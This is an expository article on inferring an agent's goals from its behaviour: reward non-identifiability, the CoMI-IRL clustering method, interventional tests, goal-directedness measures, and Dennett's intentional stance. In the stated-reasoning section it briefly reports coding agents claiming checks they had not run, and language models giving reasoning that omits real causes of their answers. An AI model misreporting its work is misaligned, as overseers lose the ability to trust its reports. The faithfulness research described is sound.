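Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell addressed in 2000 in one of the field's first papers. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Their algorithm chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, so the answer depends on this selection rule as well as the behaviour.

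Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. In other cases, two rewards, such as "reach the coin" and "go right", lead to the same behaviour in the observed environments but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments can show which of the two it is pursuing.

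Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse problem, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only $\pi$. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. An agent that runs right towards a coin therefore has at least these explanations:

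| Reward | Planner | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for the coin | Makes the total reward as high as possible | Runs right |
| −1 for the coin | Makes the total reward as low as possible | Runs right |
| 0 for everything | Runs right whatever the reward is | Runs right |
| +1 for each step to the right | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Runs right |

An agent that collects coins could have a reward function that favors coins and a planner that maximizes reward, or a reward function that penalizes coins and a planner that minimizes reward. Testing on new levels can't rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same policy everywhere.

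Preferring the simplest explanation may not identify the sensible pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. They argue that the trivial explanations, such as a planner that ignores the reward, are among the simplest, and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

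A reward can fit the observed behaviour and still be wrong, and someone who acts on it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a plausible mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

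Their argument is about humans, but the mathematics applies to any policy. An analyst of a trained agent has more information, because she usually knows the reward and the training algorithm. This information makes it very implausible that the agent hates coins. It helps much less in deciding whether the agent learned to "reach the coin" or "go right", since training on the normal levels rewards both equally.

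Several rewards can fit the data equally well, even if the data is infinite. In later work, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe exactly how much ambiguity remains with each kind of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. They do this by identifying the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same. They also examine how the ambiguity affects the intended uses of the reward. It does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision.

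*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts this in a compact form. Let $f$ be the function that turns an agent's reward into the data an observer sees, such as its policy. Two rewards belong to the same group if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2).$$

A learning method based on this data can find the right group of rewards but not the right reward within it. For example, suppose an agent with an endless task chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it prefers better actions. Adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every action by the same amount, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so the old and new rewards belong to the same group. The grouping depends on the assumed form of $f$, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With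 Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that discount future rewards non-exponentially.

Clustering an agent's trajectories can lose information about its reward but cannot add any, because the cluster labels are computed from the trajectories. If no method can tell two rewards apart from the full recordings, none can tell them apart from the cluster labels.

### A reward for each cluster

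The recordings may also come from several agents with different goals. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover all the goals. Most methods look for the rewards and the groups at the same time, and assign each trajectory to the reward most likely to have produced it. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which clusters the trajectories first and then learns one reward per cluster.

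CoMI-IRL trains a transformer to produce an embedding of each trajectory. During training, the transformer processes each trajectory twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. It learns to place the two embeddings close together and those of other trajectories further away. CoMI-IRL then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, which forms a graph. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece is a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for densely connected parts to use as clusters. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method then learns a reward from each cluster separately.

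The researchers tested this on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained separate policies for three or six known goals and recorded 100 trajectories per policy. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the goals. K-means and Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier multi-intention method, were given the correct number of goals, which they need in advance but CoMI-IRL does not.

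| Robot | Goals | k-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. It can reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, just as the robot can pass the pillar on either side. CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters for the six goals, one for each combination of goal and elbow position. If each goal's 100 trajectories had been split evenly between two clusters with no errors, the index would be 0.62. The reported 0.63 is therefore consistent with an almost perfect grouping by strategy, which scores badly only because the test compares clusters with goals.

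In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the fingertip, but a reward learned from a cluster with the elbow bent one way also penalises bending it the other way, so it misrepresents the goal. Mone and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match. The average distance for Reacher was 0.711 with their better version, worse than the 0.621 of Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number of goals. Taking the higher of the two learned rewards for each goal reduced the distance to 0.537, but an analyst can do this only if she knows which clusters share a goal.

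For the other four robots, CoMI-IRL's rewards were closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's were. CoMI-IRL's better version on each robot still had an average distance of 0.336 to 0.576 from the true rewards, so even perfect clustering didn't recover them exactly.

The method assumes that each trajectory comes from an optimal policy for one reward, which covers both the task and the strategy. By this definition, an elbow position can be part of an intention. Assuming optimal behaviour also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it rules out irrational agents. In the Reacher test, a single policy for each goal produced both elbow positions, so the method separated two strategies within one policy. But each policy had been trained for only one goal, so the results don't show whether the method can find several goals within one policy. If an analyst gave it a single agent's episodes,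 it would still return a reward for every cluster, including clusters that differ only because the episodes began differently.

### "Indecisive" and "misunderstood the environment"

Published cluster analyses often describe what an agent wanted or believed. Two examples come from the StarCraft II and Mountain Car studies.

Sequeira and colleagues took the trained StarCraft agent's wandering as a sign of indecision. The evidence supports the claim that the episodes are alike, but it doesn't favour indecision over other explanations. Wandering away from the enemy may have kept the army alive, and the agent could have learned to do this if training penalised losses. The trained agent lost all its units in only 24% of its episodes, compared with 63% for the random agent, and ran out of time in 64%, compared with 34%. The researchers also describe the units as seemingly avoiding contact.

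An analyst could test whether the agent is wandering because it is indecisive or because it is avoiding the enemy. If it is indecisive, its action probabilities should be nearly equal while it wanders, or it should keep reversing its choices in similar situations. If it is avoiding the enemy, its army should move away when the analyst puts enemy units closer, and the army's route should change with their position.

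For Sequeira and colleagues, the core of the problem is the difference between intentional and accidental patterns. Their comparison with a random agent rules out patterns that arise by chance, but not by-products of a different goal. On normal CoinRun levels, an agent that only goes right would collect far more coins than a random one, so the comparison would make collecting coins look intentional.

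In Mountain Car, Remman and Lekkas wrote that the policy had misunderstood the environment in two regions. They suggested that in one of them the agent inferred it had enough energy to climb the hill. Forcing different actions raised the return in both regions, so the original actions were not the best ones. But a mistaken belief is only one possible cause. The training algorithm produces a policy that chooses actions partly at random, and the researchers replaced each random choice with the average action to get repeatable results. The average may be a poor choice where small differences matter. Training may also have stopped too early to correct an error that added only four or five steps.

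The training algorithm's learned value estimates for actions offer another test. If the estimate was higher for the better action, the network had the relevant information but the policy failed to use it. If it was higher for the worse action, "misunderstood" would be a more reasonable description. The permeable wall in CoinRun shows that a policy can be inconsistent with its value estimates.

### Tests that separate goals

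To support a claim about intent, the analyst has to create a situation in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Clusters can help her decide where to look, because they show which behaviour needs explaining and when it starts.

Changing the environment is the most direct way to test what an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way. The training levels could not have shown whether colour or shape mattered more.

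The agent must be able to notice the change. Moving a coin works because the agent can see it. If an experimenter secretly made the Starport useless, a trained agent would probably still capture it at first, whether it wanted the aircraft or had only learned a habit.

An agent may also fail in a changed environment because the task has become harder. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks for this. It finds states where the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state reachable in one step, since decisions there often matter most. It starts the agent in such a state and forces one feature to a fixed value, which breaks that feature's usual connection with the features that cause it. It also trains alternative policies, each limited to some of the features. If the original policy fails in the changed environment and an alternative succeeds, the task is still possible, and the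 original policy probably relied on the wrong feature.

Forced actions, which tested for mistakes in Mountain Car, can also test for a goal. The experimenter pushes the agent off course and sees whether it finds another way to the same outcome. Suppose the robot has gone left of the pillar and the experimenter moves it to the right. If its goal is to reach the door, it should carry on along the right-hand side, but if it has only memorised a series of movements, it should get lost.

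With access to the network, an analyst can also intervene on activations. Suppose she finds a direction $v$ in the activations $h$ that tracks the position of the coin. She can replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, so that the later layers receive the signal for a coin further left while the screen stays the same. If the agent turns left, its actions depend on the coin position represented in the network. If its actions don't change, the network may represent the coin without using it, or the analyst may have found the wrong direction. A large $\alpha$ can produce activations that never occur in normal play, so she should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

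None of these tests covers every possible goal. The permeable wall test distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall", but other goals that nobody has thought of may also fit all the results so far.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues used a method that compares two explanations of a trajectory. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and the other is a mixture of "devices", fixed policies that don't optimise anything. If $\eta$ stands for the probability of each goal or device before the observation, the two mixtures are

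$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The researchers tested this in a small grid world. The method gave a policy that headed for the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that always found the real goal. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere scored only 0.0674. The method can therefore tell a policy with the wrong goal from one that is lost. It works in the grid world because the only possible goals are the accessible squares. The researchers concede that in larger environments it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities, and that the computation quickly becomes impossible.

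*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) asks how well a given goal predicts the agent's actions. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. For every average utility that is possible, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form the set $Q_U$. The score is the accuracy of the best predictor among them, compared with guessing evenly between the $n$ actions:

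$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \Big( \log q(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n} \Big).$$

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right, and always goes right. The table shows its scores, which can be at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

| Position of the coin | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
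| Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random, visible to the agent | 0 | 0.69 |

When the coin is always on the right, the scores are equal, because two goals that give every trajectory the same utility have the same set $Q_U$. The measure therefore has the same limit as clusters. When the coin is always on the left, the score for the coin is still at its maximum, because $Q_U$ also contains the policy with the lowest possible utility, which predicts the agent perfectly. On this measure, the agent seems to be deliberately avoiding the coin. Only random coin positions show that the coin doesn't affect the agent's choice.

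*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds. It also argues that it is hard to define what would count as a goal inside the network, which is a problem for methods that look for one there. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in multi-agent simulations. The table supports part of this criticism, since the score depends on which utilities and environments the researcher chooses. That seems a reason to report those choices with the score, much as an analyst should report how she measured the distance between episodes. The comparison still isn't arbitrary, because "go right" clearly predicts this agent better once the coin's position varies.

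### Stated reasoning

Language-model agents often write down reasons for their actions, but these reasons may not reveal their intent. By Bayes' rule, a statement such as "I am looking for the cause of the error" favours one goal over another only if an agent with the first goal is more likely to write it. A model trained on human text, and perhaps rewarded for answers that people like, may write a sensible reason regardless of what led to the action.

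Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the output. To test this, they often add a hint to a question and pick out the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. If the written reasoning in those cases doesn't mention the hint, it has left out a cause of the answer. Language models have failed such tests, so their reasoning can read well and still be incomplete. Researchers also change or cut the reasoning and check whether the final action changes.

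The coding agents that built the environments for Aggarwal and colleagues sometimes reported checks they had not done. In *Divergent Paths*, adding the agents' reasoning to their actions and the results did not improve predictions of success. The reasoning may still have been accurate, but repeated information already present in the actions.

An agent's stated reasoning is most useful as a source of predictions. If an agent writes that it is editing a file to make a failing test pass, the analyst can make the test pass beforehand and see whether the agent still edits the file. The analyst can also cluster runs by their actions and compare the stated reasons within each cluster. If runs with different stated reasons respond differently to the same change, the reasons carry information about the agent's goal. If the runs all respond alike, the reasons may differ in little more than wording.

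### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question whether an analyst who can predict an agent has anything more to find out about its intent. He distinguished between predicting a system from the laws of physics, from what it was designed to do, and from what a rational agent should do given its beliefs and desires. He called the last approach the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer can predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if this approach reliably predicts its behaviour in many situations, and no separate inner fact is needed to make the description true.

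If Dennett is right, the step from "this goal predicts what the agent does" to "the agent intends this goal" is much smaller than the table of claims suggests. An analyst wouldn't need to find a representation of the coin in the network. The objection that a program can't really want anything would also be much weaker.

Even on Dennett's view, ordinary games are not enough to identify the CoinRun agent's goal. "It wants the coin" predicts the agent's behavior perfectly on normal levels but badly once the coin is moved, while "it wants to go right" predicts it in both cases, including the agent's passage through the wall. Someone who takes this view would therefore attribute the second goal, but would need the same changed levels to find that out, because a cluster of ordinary games predicts only behavior in other ordinary games.

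Prediction alone can't rule out the explanation that the agent hates coins but is perfectly bad at avoiding them, because that explanation predicts the agent equally well in every environment. Dennett's intentional stance rules it out by assuming from the start that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to add this kind of assumption, but it works less well for agents that often act badly, such as the trained StarCraft agent.

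Dennett's critics hold that the internal mechanism matters too. A huge table that listed the right move for every situation would be as predictable as an agent that works out its moves, but many people would hesitate to say that the table wants anything. The Breakout agents that read hint pixels raise a similar doubt. As long as the hints are correct, "it wants to return the ball" predicts these agents as well as it predicts the ones that ignored the hints. Dennett could reply that the two kinds of agent would soon behave differently if the hints were wrong. That reply works when someone can run the test, but an analyst can't run it with only a fixed set of recordings.
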